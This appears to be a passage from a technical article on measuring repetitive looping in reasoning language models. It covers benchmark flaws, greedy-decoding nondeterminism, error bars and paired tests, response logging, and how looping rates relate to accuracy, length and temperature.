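The looping rates on AIME are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a single response per problem. If so, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 6.67% is two loops in 30 responses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. These intervals are too wide to rank the models on AIME, but the increase in looping from AIME to LoopBench is much too large to be chance.

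Some of that jump may come from faulty problems. Duan and colleagues print one example of each task, and two of the seven examples have no solution. In the path problem, a model has to cross a four-dimensional grid from a point whose coordinates add up to 0 to one whose coordinates add up to 36. Each move changes the sum by one, and every point in between whose sum is divisible by 3 is an obstacle, so no path can get past a sum of 3. In the deduction puzzle, sixteen people, each with a number, stand in a four-by-four grid, and everyone knows that each row adds up to 50. Each person can see the other three numbers in their row and could find their own by subtraction, but in the puzzle nobody does so for 35 rounds.

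A third example asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimals are zeros. The example exceeds the study's cap of 500 digits, and a model that writes each digit as a separate token would be flagged as looping for giving the correct answer. It is unclear how many of the 700 problems have such faults. LoopBench is a good source of loops to study, but its rates are weak evidence of how often a model would loop in ordinary use.

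### Why greedy repeats are not independent

Under greedy decoding, 20 repeats of a problem can produce different responses because of rounding, although in theory they should all be identical. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When a server runs a model, the order of the additions depends on the batch size (the number of requests processed together), which depends on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect when a prompt is processed in a batch rather than alone.

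The rounding differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the most probable next token was "know" at 49.75%, followed by "have" at 43.91%. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two responses differed from that token on.

Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, GPU count and batch size. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12. The length of its response to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Loops could explain much of this, since one version of a response may loop up to the limit of 32,768 tokens while another finishes early. These figures are for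 BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers. Du and Khan (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

Greedy repeats are still not independent. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses, all with the same first 102 tokens. In the letter-pairing example, the teacher's five greedy continuations had only two distinct versions. Twenty greedy repeats of a problem may therefore contain only two or three different responses, or just one if the batch size never changes. They provide much less information than 20 separate problems would.

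### Error bars

The simplest error bar treats each observation as an independent draw. For a looping rate $p$ measured on $n$ observations, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A greedy looping rate of 30%, measured on 60 problems with 20 responses each, has a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points if $n$ is 1,200. But if the repeats of each problem all agree, there are effectively only 60 observations, and the margin is about 12 points. The true rate for problems of this kind could then plausibly be between 18% and 42%, a wider range than the 27% to 33% given by the first calculation.

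Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method that also works when repeats agree only partly. The tester first averages the repeats of each problem. If $x_i$ is the share of responses to problem $i$ that loop, and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all $n$ problems, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

and the margin is 1.96 times that. When all repeats agree, every $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and the margin is again about 12 points. At higher temperatures the repeats are separate random draws, so more of the $x_i$ fall in between and the margin shrinks. If they had a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, it would be 7.6 points.

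*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeats can shrink the margin of error only so far, because they reduce only prediction noise. Suppose looping probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, as Miller assumes for accuracy. Then 60 problems with 20 responses each give a margin of 7.7 points. The same 1,200 responses give 4.0 points if they cover 300 problems four times each, and 2.8 points if they cover 1,200 problems once.

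The case for more problems is even stronger at temperature 0. For a greedy looping rate of 30%, the 198 GPQA questions would give a margin of 6.4 points if repeats agree, so the smaller check is more precise than the main experiment. One or two greedy responses per problem would be enough, leaving the rest of the computing time for new problems. If the tester cared only about those 60 problems, the margin would need to cover only prediction noise, but people usually take a looping rate to describe the model.

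The published looping rates of 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones differ by 38 points. With 20 problems in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 26 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The 7-point gap between R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and OpenThinker3-1.5B under the usual detection rule could easily be chance, because its margin is about 17 points if the two rates are treated as separate samples.

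Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise, and Miller advises against it even for measuring accuracy. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, each probability becomes 0 or 1, which removes the noise between repeats but triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature is even worse for measuring looping, because it usually changes the looping rate itself.

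Problems can also be related. LoopBench has 700 problems but only seven tasks, and a model that loops on one long division will probably loop on others, so its rates are best read task by task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which uses several paraphrases of each question, handles this by resampling whole questions. For looping, the tester would draw 60 problems at random from the 60, with replacement, keep all the responses to each one drawn, recompute the rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. The paper also cites an estimate that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does these calculations for repeated responses and for comparisons between models.

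### Comparing two conditions on the same problems

Testers can more easily detect whether a change to a model or its settings affects looping if they run both versions on the same problems. A hard problem tends to be hard for both versions, so its difficulty cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from the other. In Wang's example, which measures accuracy on 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the tester compares only the averages. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

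With one response per problem, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the problems where one version loops and the other doesn't. If the change made no difference, the model should be as likely to start looping on each of these problems as to stop, like the toss of a fair coin. If there are seven such problems, the probability that all seven change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016.

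jiguack's *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* (2026) is a version of Qwen3.5-9B retrained to loop less. Its model card originally attributed the base model's loops to compression of the cache, the stored intermediate results that save the model from reprocessing earlier text at every step. In August 2026 the developer ran the base model with and without compression on the same 153 MATH-500 problems, allowing about 8,000 tokens of output. The model looped on 74 problems (48.4%) in both runs, and the McNemar test gave a p-value of 1.00. The developer then withdrew the explanation.

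A p-value of 1.00 shows only that as many problems started looping with compression as stopped, and the card does not give the number that changed. If 20 problems had changed, ten each way, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 6 points, so compression could still have a small effect. It clearly isn't the main cause of looping, though, because the model loops on almost half the problems without it. The prompts were short, at 50 to 150 tokens, so the test covers compression of the model's own output but not of long prompts.

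The same card reports a comparison in which looping did change. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the base model looped on 57.5% of the 153 problems and the retrained model on 34.0%. Retraining stopped looping on 46 problems and introduced it on 10. The difference of 23.5 points has a margin of error of 8.8 points when calculated from the paired results for each problem, and 10.8 when calculated from the two averages.

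The developer also had to correct the test set, because 70 of the 100 problems in an earlier set had supplied training material for the retrained model. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75% after retraining on that set, and from 54.2% to 68.0% on the 153 clean problems. The gain was almost identical, but both original scores were about 7 points too high, and only a rerun could have confirmed the gain. The rerun also contradicted a warning in the card that retraining was neutral or harmful at one cache size, where the clean problems showed a gain of 11.1 points.

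Lazaridis and colleagues guarded against this problem by choosing their changes to the Gemma models using one set of prompts and random seeds, then freezing them and measuring looping on other prompts and seeds. The number of loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses per version. The test is fair but narrow, because the 384 responses came from only six prompts, four of which were rewordings of prompts from the first set.

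Many published comparisons leave out the information needed for a paired test. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two training methods on the 30 AIME problems of 2025, with 32 responses to each problem per method. It reports looping rates of 48.1% and 26.5% under a loose rule that counts self-correction phrases, among other signs. The margin of error on the 48.1% is 3 points if all 960 responses count as independent and 18 points if only the 30 problems do. The true margin is between the two, and a reader would need the looping rate for each problem to calculate it.

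### What to store for each response

A tester who keeps only a yes or no for each response can't later apply a new detector, correct a scoring error or run a paired test. Storing everything takes little space, since the text of one model's 7,200 responses would fill less than a gigabyte even if every response used its full 30,000 tokens.

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Full text, including the chain of thought | Running other detectors, checking by hand, rescoring |
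| Problem and repeat number | Averaging by problem and pairing |
| Stop reason | Telling responses that ended on their own from those that hit the budget |
| Token counts for the reasoning and the answer | Comparing length with and without loops |
| Whether the reasoning closed | Telling overflow from an answer that ran out of room |
| Position of the first answer | Finding responses that solved the problem before looping |
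| Loop onset and period | Working out which budgets and thresholds would have missed the loop |
| Seed, temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties and token budget | Repeating the run |
| Software version, number format, GPU type and count, batch size | Explaining differences between runs with the same settings |

The position of the first answer is easy to overlook. In jiguack's test with the 32,000-token limit, on 18 of the 153 problems, the base model reached the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until the software cut it off. One response repeated the same 228-word cycle 71 times. All 18 count as correct, so accuracy alone does not reveal these loops.

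The full text helped expose a scoring error in the same project. The correct answer to one problem was "east", but the scoring program deleted the word along with the formatting command around it, leaving an empty string. The base model never finished its response, so its answer was empty and the program marked it correct. The retrained model answered "East" and was marked wrong. The error could affect four of the 153 problems, and it always favours responses that don't finish, which makes it especially harmful in a study of looping.

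A saved seed cannot replace the saved text of a response, because the same seed may produce different text on other software. When Lazaridis and colleagues tried to reproduce some of Gemma 4 31B's loops with a different program for running the model, two of the responses no longer looped.

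## Reading looping rate, accuracy and length together

A tester who has saved these records can calculate six other measures with almost no extra work, and these measures make a looping rate much easier to interpret.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct responses as a share of all responses, including those with no answer |
| Length | Tokens per response, as a mean and a median |
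| Hit-limit rate | Share of responses that reach the token budget |
| Share of closed reasoning | Share of responses in which the model writes the tag that ends its reasoning |
| Time to first answer | Token position of the first answer that the scoring program can read |
| Tokens per correct answer | All tokens generated, divided by the number of correct responses |

### Pitfalls in the companion measures

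Mean and median length can move in opposite directions. Alimaskina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on three fairly easy benchmarks at full precision (16 bits per weight) and with 2-bit weights. At 2 bits, the mean length rose from 861 to 1,027 tokens, while the median fell from 689 to 492. The typical response got shorter, but a few got so long that they pulled up the mean. Rare loops have this effect, so a rising mean with a steady median is a good reason to read the longest responses.

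A hit-limit rate means little without the name of the benchmark. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), eight models reached the 32,768-token limit in under 1% of their MATH-500 responses. On AIME problems, the four reasoning models among them reached it in 6.8% to 11.4% of responses. A rate pooled over both benchmarks would depend largely on how many problems the tester included from each.

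A response can close its reasoning and still run to the limit, so the share of closed reasoning can't be calculated from the hit-limit rate. On MATH-500, the 2-bit Qwen3-8B closed its reasoning in 23.6% of responses and hit the limit in 93.4%. These add up to 117%, so at least 17% of responses did both.

Testers should count only the closing tags that the model writes itself, because some methods save tokens by inserting the tag early. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models often keep reasoning after an inserted tag. With one such method, QwQ-32B wrote a second closing tag in 40.4% of its MATH-500 responses. In a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation on the same benchmark, they never saw this after a tag that the model had written itself.

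Time to first answer usually overestimates how long a model takes to settle on an answer, since the model may do so long before writing it in a readable form. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a test that forced the model to answer every 2,048 tokens and compared each forced answer with the final one. Of the answers forced before the model had stated its final answer in the reasoning, 65% to 86% already matched it. The measure is also undefined for responses that never reach an answer. The average over the remaining responses can therefore improve when a model gets worse, because the hardest problems drop out.

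Tokens per correct answer equals mean length divided by accuracy, so it rises when responses are longer or more often wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse, correct answers per 1,000 tokens. The paper tested two 2025 models on puzzles about people whose circumstances keep changing. o4-mini scored 76% with a mean length of 6,232 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% with a mean of 14,416, or about 8,200 and 19,200 tokens per correct answer. Gemini was usually right when it finished but often ran out of budget, which neither its accuracy nor its tokens per correct answer would show.

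### Finished and cut-off responses

The overall accuracy $A$ and mean length $L$ are both weighted sums over finished and cut-off responses. Let $c$ be the hit-limit rate, $B$ the token budget, $a_f$ and $a_c$ the accuracy of finished and cut-off responses, and $L_f$ the mean length of finished ones. Then

$$A = (1-c)\,a_f + c\,a_c$$

$$L = (1-c)\,L_f + c\,B$$

If cut-off responses never score, the first formula reduces to the share of responses that finish multiplied by their accuracy.

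In this invented example, a tester compares two settings of one model with a budget of 30,000 tokens per response. Every response that loops uses the whole budget and scores zero, and all other responses finish within it.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Looping rate | 30% | 2% |
| Accuracy of finished responses | 60% | 50% |
| Mean length of finished responses | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 42% | 49% |
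| Overall mean length | 16,000 | 14,320 |
| Responses that finish with a wrong answer | 28% | 49% |
| Tokens per correct answer | 38,095 | 29,224 |

Setting A has an overall accuracy of 0.7 × 60% = 42% and a mean length of 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 30,000 = 16,000 tokens. Setting B has an overall accuracy of 0.98 × 50% = 49% and a mean length of 0.98 × 14,000 + 0.02 × 30,000 = 14,320 tokens. Setting B is more accurate overall and uses fewer tokens on average, although its finished responses are longer and less accurate than setting A's.

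According to the formulas, if the looping rate had fallen to 2% and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen by 16.8 points to 58.8%. But finished responses also became less accurate, which reduced that gain by 9.8 points. Fewer loops would likewise have shortened the mean response by 5,600 tokens, but longer finished responses offset 3,920 of them. The mean still fell by 1,680 tokens, so it gives no sign that finished responses became longer. The median does, rising from about 10,000 tokens to about 14,000 if finished responses are all of similar length.

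Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and unfinished responses shows that setting B also gives many more wrong answers. The shares are 42%, 28% and 30% for setting A, and 49%, 49% and 2% for setting B. Most of the responses that no longer loop are wrong, which may be worse for a user than no answer.

The ranking depends on scoring cut-off responses as zero. If more than 25% of them counted as correct under both settings, setting A would have the higher accuracy. Cut-off responses can score that well. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 512-token budget. Finished responses were correct 99.0% of the time. Cut-off responses were correct 31.8% of the time, because the scoring method could recover answers from unfinished text. With a 128-token budget, almost none of the cut-off responses contained an answer.

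In the 2-bit tests by Alimaskina and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was correct on 52.7% of GSM8K problems but closed its reasoning on only 27.1%, so at least a quarter of its responses scored as correct without closing the reasoning. This was possible because the scoring program takes the last boxed answer or, for mathematics problems without one, the last number in the text. Testers should say how they score unfinished responses, because this choice alone can determine which setting looks better.

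### Loops change which problems finish

The accuracy of finished responses fell from 60% to 50% in setting B, but the two percentages are measured on different sets of problems, so the drop doesn't show that setting B made the model's reasoning worse. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, warn that accuracy among finished responses describes a group that changes with the budget. The group also changes with the looping rate, because looping, like the budget, affects which responses finish.

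Suppose the tester used 1,000 problems, with one response to each. Setting A finished 700 and got 420 right. Setting B finished the same 700 and another 280, and got 490 right in total. At least two different histories fit these results:

| Problems | Reasoning unchanged | Reasoning worse |
|---|---|---|
| 700 that finished under both settings | 420 right, 10,000 tokens each | 350 right, 14,000 tokens each |
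| 280 that finished only under setting B | 70 right, 24,000 tokens each | 140 right, 14,000 tokens each |
| All 980 that finished under setting B | 490 right, 14,000 tokens each | 490 right, 14,000 tokens each |

In the middle column, setting B matches setting A on the problems the model could already finish and solves 70 new ones, which are harder and take longer. In the right-hand column, setting B solves fewer of the problems the model could already finish, but the drop in looping hides this loss. The averages over finished responses are identical in the two columns.

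The middle column is often the more plausible of the two because most models loop more on hard problems, which keeps many of those problems out of the finished group. When the loops stop, those problems join the group and lower its average accuracy, even if the model reasons as well as before.

To tell the two histories apart, the tester has to compare accuracy and length on the problems where responses finish under both settings. This comparison is biased because it leaves out the hardest problems. When there are several responses per problem, those that finish may also be the ones that happened to start well. The tester should therefore keep overall accuracy, which counts every response, as the main result and use the matched comparison to explain it.

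A response can be cut off at the token limit without its reasoning having failed. Jiang and colleagues treat its eventual length and correctness as unknown, much as survival time is unknown for a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. They give three responses by a compressed Qwen3-8B to a problem that asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, and another reached a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and it could well have succeeded with more room. A response that has been repeating one sentence for thousands of tokens probably could not, so it makes sense to count cut-off responses with and without loops separately.

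### Loops before and after an answer

Alimaskina and colleagues distinguish loops that begin before the model has found an answer, which they call path-finding failures, from loops that begin afterwards, which they call commitment failures. They classify each looping response by checking whether a readable answer appears before the loop.

After a commitment failure, software can often return the answer the model has already written. After a path-finding failure, there is no answer to return, so the problem needs a new attempt or a stronger model. A path-finding failure nearly always lowers accuracy, but a commitment failure may only waste tokens, depending on how the scoring program handles unfinished text.

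This method probably counts some commitment failures as path-finding failures, because models often write their answers down late. If a model has settled on an answer but starts looping before putting it in a box, the program finds no answer before the loop. Forcing the model to answer just before the loop starts would classify failures better, but it takes an extra run for every looping response.

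A model that keeps reasoning after it reaches an answer is not necessarily looping. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that five models produce 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Much of this text is rechecking and rephrasing, which may be wasteful, but a model that rechecks its work and then stops has still committed to an answer.

The distinction may explain why the Phi-4 reasoning models, unlike the others that Pipis and colleagues tested, looped more on easy problems. Phi-4-reasoning often gets stuck while presenting its answer. It only gets to that stage if it reaches a solution, which happens more often on easy problems.

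Phi-4-reasoning's training may be responsible. It learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini, while the other models in the study learned from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also received some reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and looped about as often. Pipis and colleagues call their explanation preliminary and don't report how many loops began after an answer. If it is right, these models' loops mainly keep easy problems out of the finished group, which reverses the selection effect. A fix could then raise the accuracy of finished responses even if the reasoning stayed the same.

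### How looping and accuracy changed with 2-bit weights

The best evidence on how these measures move together comes from the 2-bit tests. Alimaskina and colleagues compressed the weights of two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using GPTQ, a standard method. They tested the models on up to nine benchmarks, from competition mathematics to everyday common sense, which gave 17 model-benchmark pairs. The token budget was about 32,000 and the temperature was 0.6. For each measure, they calculated how closely its change from full precision to 2 bits followed the change in accuracy.

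| Change in | Correlation with change in accuracy (Pearson) | Correlation of ranks (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Looping rate | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| Hit-limit rate | −0.83 | −0.89 |
| Reasoning length | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Share of closed reasoning | +0.73 | +0.90 |
| Time to first answer | +0.70 | +0.62 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell in exact proportion to the rise in looping. The measured correlation of −0.85 is strong, but with only 17 pairs, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.94 to −0.62. The true uncertainty is larger because all the pairs come from two related models and each result comes from a single run. The data therefore cannot show whether looping predicts lost accuracy better than the hit-limit rate does. The measures also overlap heavily, since a response that loops to the limit adds to the looping rate, the hit-limit rate and the length.

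The positive correlation for time to first answer looks odd, because it means the first answer tended to come relatively early where accuracy fell most. The correlation is probably positive because the average leaves out responses that contain no answer.

The researchers sorted the 17 pairs into four groups by loss of accuracy and share of closed reasoning. The figures below are averages over the pairs in each group.

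| Group | Pairs | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, 2 bits | Closed reasoning, 2 bits | Mean length, full precision | Mean length, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 3 | 95.3% | 93.7% | 99.8% | 861 | 1,027 |
| Less accurate, but reasoning still closes | 3 | 87.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% | 396 | 738 |
| Unstable reasoning | 8 | 85.8% | 63.0% | 65.0% | 1,792 | 12,222 |
| Collapsed | 3 | 73.8% | 17.0% | 40.5% | 9,111 | 24,978 |

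In the second row, accuracy falls by more than seven points although nearly every response closes its reasoning. The clearest case is Qwen3-32B on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. Its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, but it closed its reasoning 98% of the time, so looping can explain very little of the loss.

Even where looping is common, it may explain only part of the loss in accuracy. On the 2026 AIME, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 70.0% at full precision to 16.7% at 2 bits. The 2-bit model closed its reasoning on 66.7% of the problems, so at least half of its responses closed their reasoning and were still wrong. If all the other responses had been right, accuracy would have reached only 50%, 20 points below full precision.

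The researchers' loop rescue raised the 2-bit Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%, compared with 92.4% for the full-precision model. The rescue returns an answer written before the loop or, if there is none, reruns the problem at full precision.

Most of that gain probably came from the full-precision reruns. Alimaskina and colleagues give no exact split, but they write that the collapsed pairs recovered mostly this way. Returning an earlier answer can't add much accuracy, because the scoring program already looks for the last boxed answer in an unfinished response. If reruns supplied the whole 57-point gain and were right 92.4% of the time, the full-precision model must have redone about 62% of the problems.

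For the collapsed pairs, the researchers estimate that the 2-bit models alone ran at 0.44 times the speed of full precision, because they generated each token faster but wrote much longer responses. With the rescue, the speed was 1.09 times that of full precision, hardly better than using the larger format from the start. The rescue results show that a loop is a good signal for handing over a problem, but not that the 2-bit model could solve 74% of the problems if it stopped looping.

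Another test gives better evidence that some of the ability that seemed lost was still there. The full-precision model wrote a short plan, and the 2-bit model carried it out. On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 80.6%, and adding the rescue raised it to 87.2%. A plan seems to help a model that loses track of its reasoning, but not one that gets its facts wrong. For the pairs whose reasoning still closed normally, planning added only 0.2 points on average.

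Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, reduced repetition through training rather than rescue. They trained a low-bit model on its own responses, using the full-precision original's token probabilities to guide each step. They counted wrong answers caused by repetition separately from other errors. With a 2-bit Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, earlier training methods left repetitive errors on 11.4% to 54.0% of the questions, and theirs left them on 2.4%. Accuracy rose from 60.6% under the best earlier method to 69.3%, mostly because repetitive errors fell.

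This is stronger evidence than the rescue, because the 2-bit model produced all the answers itself. Dividing up the wrong answers also shows directly how much looping lowers accuracy. But it leaves out loops in responses that score as correct, so it would miss many of Phi-4-reasoning's loops.

### Overflow and the cost of a correct answer

In the 2-bit tests, compression damaged the models, so that damage might have caused both the looping and the mistakes. Twist and colleagues studied undamaged models on 3,789 programming tasks in six benchmark settings. Overflow, in which the reasoning uses up the whole budget, depended heavily on the model and the task. On EvalPlus, where models write short functions, NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of tasks, while the larger Qwen models almost never did. Overflow was much more common in competitive programming.

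Several models also overflowed often when they only had to work out what input a short function had received. The answer to that question is very short, so long programs are not the main reason for the overflows.

Loops appeared in 94% of the overflowed responses, but in only 1% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered. The hit-limit rate would therefore be a fair substitute for the looping rate for most of these seven models if the text were unavailable. It would be a poor substitute for OLMo3-7B, because 38% of that model's overflowed responses had no detected loop.

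Twist and colleagues tested whether the overflow reduces accuracy by inserting the closing tag after a set number of reasoning tokens, which forces the model to answer. With the best limit, the average accuracy of CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model trained for programming, rose by almost 20 points. Many of its overflowed responses evidently came from tasks it could solve. The researchers chose this limit after seeing the results, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

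Reducing overflow did not always improve accuracy. One prompt instructed the models to consider a few key points, such as inputs and edge cases, instead of reasoning step by step. It cut Qwen3-8B's average overflow from 21.4% to 3.6%, but accuracy stayed about the same. That prompt and another that asked for brief reasoning each lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although that model had rarely overflowed before.

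The study also reports tokens per correct answer, averaged over the six settings. For Llama-R1-8B, the figure fell from roughly 300,000 to 61,000 with the best reasoning limit. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from about 32,000 to 8,100 with reasoning switched off. But reasoning made the Qwen models considerably more accurate on the harder tasks. It raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 points on one competitive-programming benchmark and by 30 on another.

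The figure of 300,000 is also much higher than the roughly 52,000 tokens per correct answer implied by Llama-R1-8B's overall averages, which were about 15,000 tokens per response and 29% accuracy. The researchers calculated the ratio for each benchmark and then averaged the six ratios. If a model solves only 1% of the tasks on one benchmark and writes 30,000 tokens each time, that benchmark has a ratio of 3 million and adds 500,000 to the average. Dividing total tokens by total correct answers avoids this problem, and Kaiser and colleagues recommend pooling in the same way. The direction of the change for Llama-R1-8B is believable, but its size may mostly be due to one or two very hard benchmarks.

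### Common patterns

Temperature and token budget also affect all of these measures, so the patterns below apply only to comparisons where both are the same.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Looping falls and accuracy rises, with no change on problems that already finished | The change rescued looping responses without harming others | Whether the gain holds on new problems |
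| Looping falls and overall accuracy rises, but finished responses are less accurate | Harder problems now finish, or the reasoning got worse | Problems that finish under both settings |
| Looping falls, but the hit-limit rate does not | Semantic loops or very long reasoning replaced verbatim loops | The text of cut-off responses |
| Looping falls, but accuracy does not change | The model could not solve the problems it looped on, or new mistakes cancel the gain | Gains and losses on each problem |
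| Accuracy falls while looping stays rare and reasoning closes normally | Wrong facts or faulty steps | A sample of wrong answers |
| Looping and accuracy are both high | Many loops begin after the answer | Position of the first answer relative to the onset |
| The hit-limit rate is high, but looping is rare | The budget is too small, or the detector misses loops | A larger budget and a check by hand |
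| Mean length rises while the median stays level or falls | A few very long responses, possibly loops | The longest responses |
| Tokens per correct answer and accuracy both fall | The model saves tokens but solves fewer problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |

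## Temperature: fewer loops, but not always shorter reasoning

Raising the temperature is the usual remedy for looping, and it mostly works. Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 1. Looping fell as temperature rose in all nine, and had largely disappeared at the higher settings. Accuracy often improves as well. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 61.7% on a test set under greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. It attributes the difference to loops and responses that hit the length limit.

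At high temperatures, both OpenThinker3 students still write substantially longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B, even though none of the three models loops much. Removing the loops ought to bring OpenThinker3-1.5B much closer to QwQ-32B, which rarely loops. If the 30% of the student's greedy responses that loop all run to the 30,000-token limit, they contribute 9,000 tokens to its mean length.

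Pipis and colleagues think that the students learned their teacher's behaviour imperfectly, and that temperature hides one symptom of those errors without correcting them. Nobody knows the exact probabilities a real teacher assigns to each possible next step, so they tested the idea on a small artificial task where they could set the probabilities.

### How a hard step turns into a loop

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates something earlier with probability 0.3. Restating is the same easy action every time, but which of five possible steps is correct depends on the problem. If the five steps are equally common in the training data and the student hasn't learned to predict which one is correct, it splits the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each step a probability of 0.14 while restating stays at 0.3.

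Proposition 3.1 of the paper makes this exact. There are $n$ equally likely kinds of context. In context $i$, the training data contain the hard action $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and the easy action $a_0$ with probability $p$. A learner that cannot tell the contexts apart must use one set of probabilities $q$ for all of them. Its average training loss is

$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

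which is smallest when $q_0 = p$ and every $q_i = (1-p)/n$. The easy action is then the most probable one whenever $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$. With $p = 0.3$ that is 2.33, so confusion among just three steps is enough.

Under greedy decoding, a perfect learner would always take the correct step, because 0.7 is greater than 0.3. The confused student always takes the easy action, because 0.3 is greater than 0.14. If the easy action leads back to the same decision, the student repeats the choice and loops. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

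### What temperature does to the hard step

Dividing a model's scores by the temperature $t$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling. Applied to the student's probabilities, this gives:

| Temperature | Easy action | Each of the five steps | Average visits before taking any step | Chance that the step taken is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | never leaves | – |
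| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 20% |

Raising the temperature gets the student out of the loop quickly, but the student still picks the wrong step four times out of five at every temperature (last column). Each wrong step leads to a detour, so responses can still be long without loops.

The artificial task, which builds on earlier work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, turns this decision into a walk through a graph. A start node leads to a root with five branches of four steps each, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The model reads the start, the goal and a shuffled list of connections with random labels, then writes a walk as a sequence of nodes. In the training walks, each move goes one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right branch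 at the root is the hard part to learn, while later moves are easy because there is only one way forward.

Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on 2 million such walks. The results here come from the third version of the paper, dated October 2026. In earlier versions, the model processed padding (filler tokens that make training examples equally long) as if it were real text. The researchers retrained the affected models, and some results changed, but the main conclusions held. The experiments on real reasoning models did not have this error.

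As expected, the transformer looped between the start and the root under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in 5.48% of walks, while picking a branch at random would give 20%. At higher temperatures the loops shrank, but accuracy rose only to about 20%. The training walks never entered a wrong branch, so the model had not learned to try a different one after returning to the start.

In a second version, the training walks did explore. At the root, they took the correct branch with probability 0.5, took one of the other four branches with a combined probability of 0.2, and jumped back with probability 0.3. Greedy accuracy was near zero because the model still moved back and forth between the start and the root, but accuracy reached 72.25% at a temperature of 1. A perfect learner succeeds almost every time within the same token budget.

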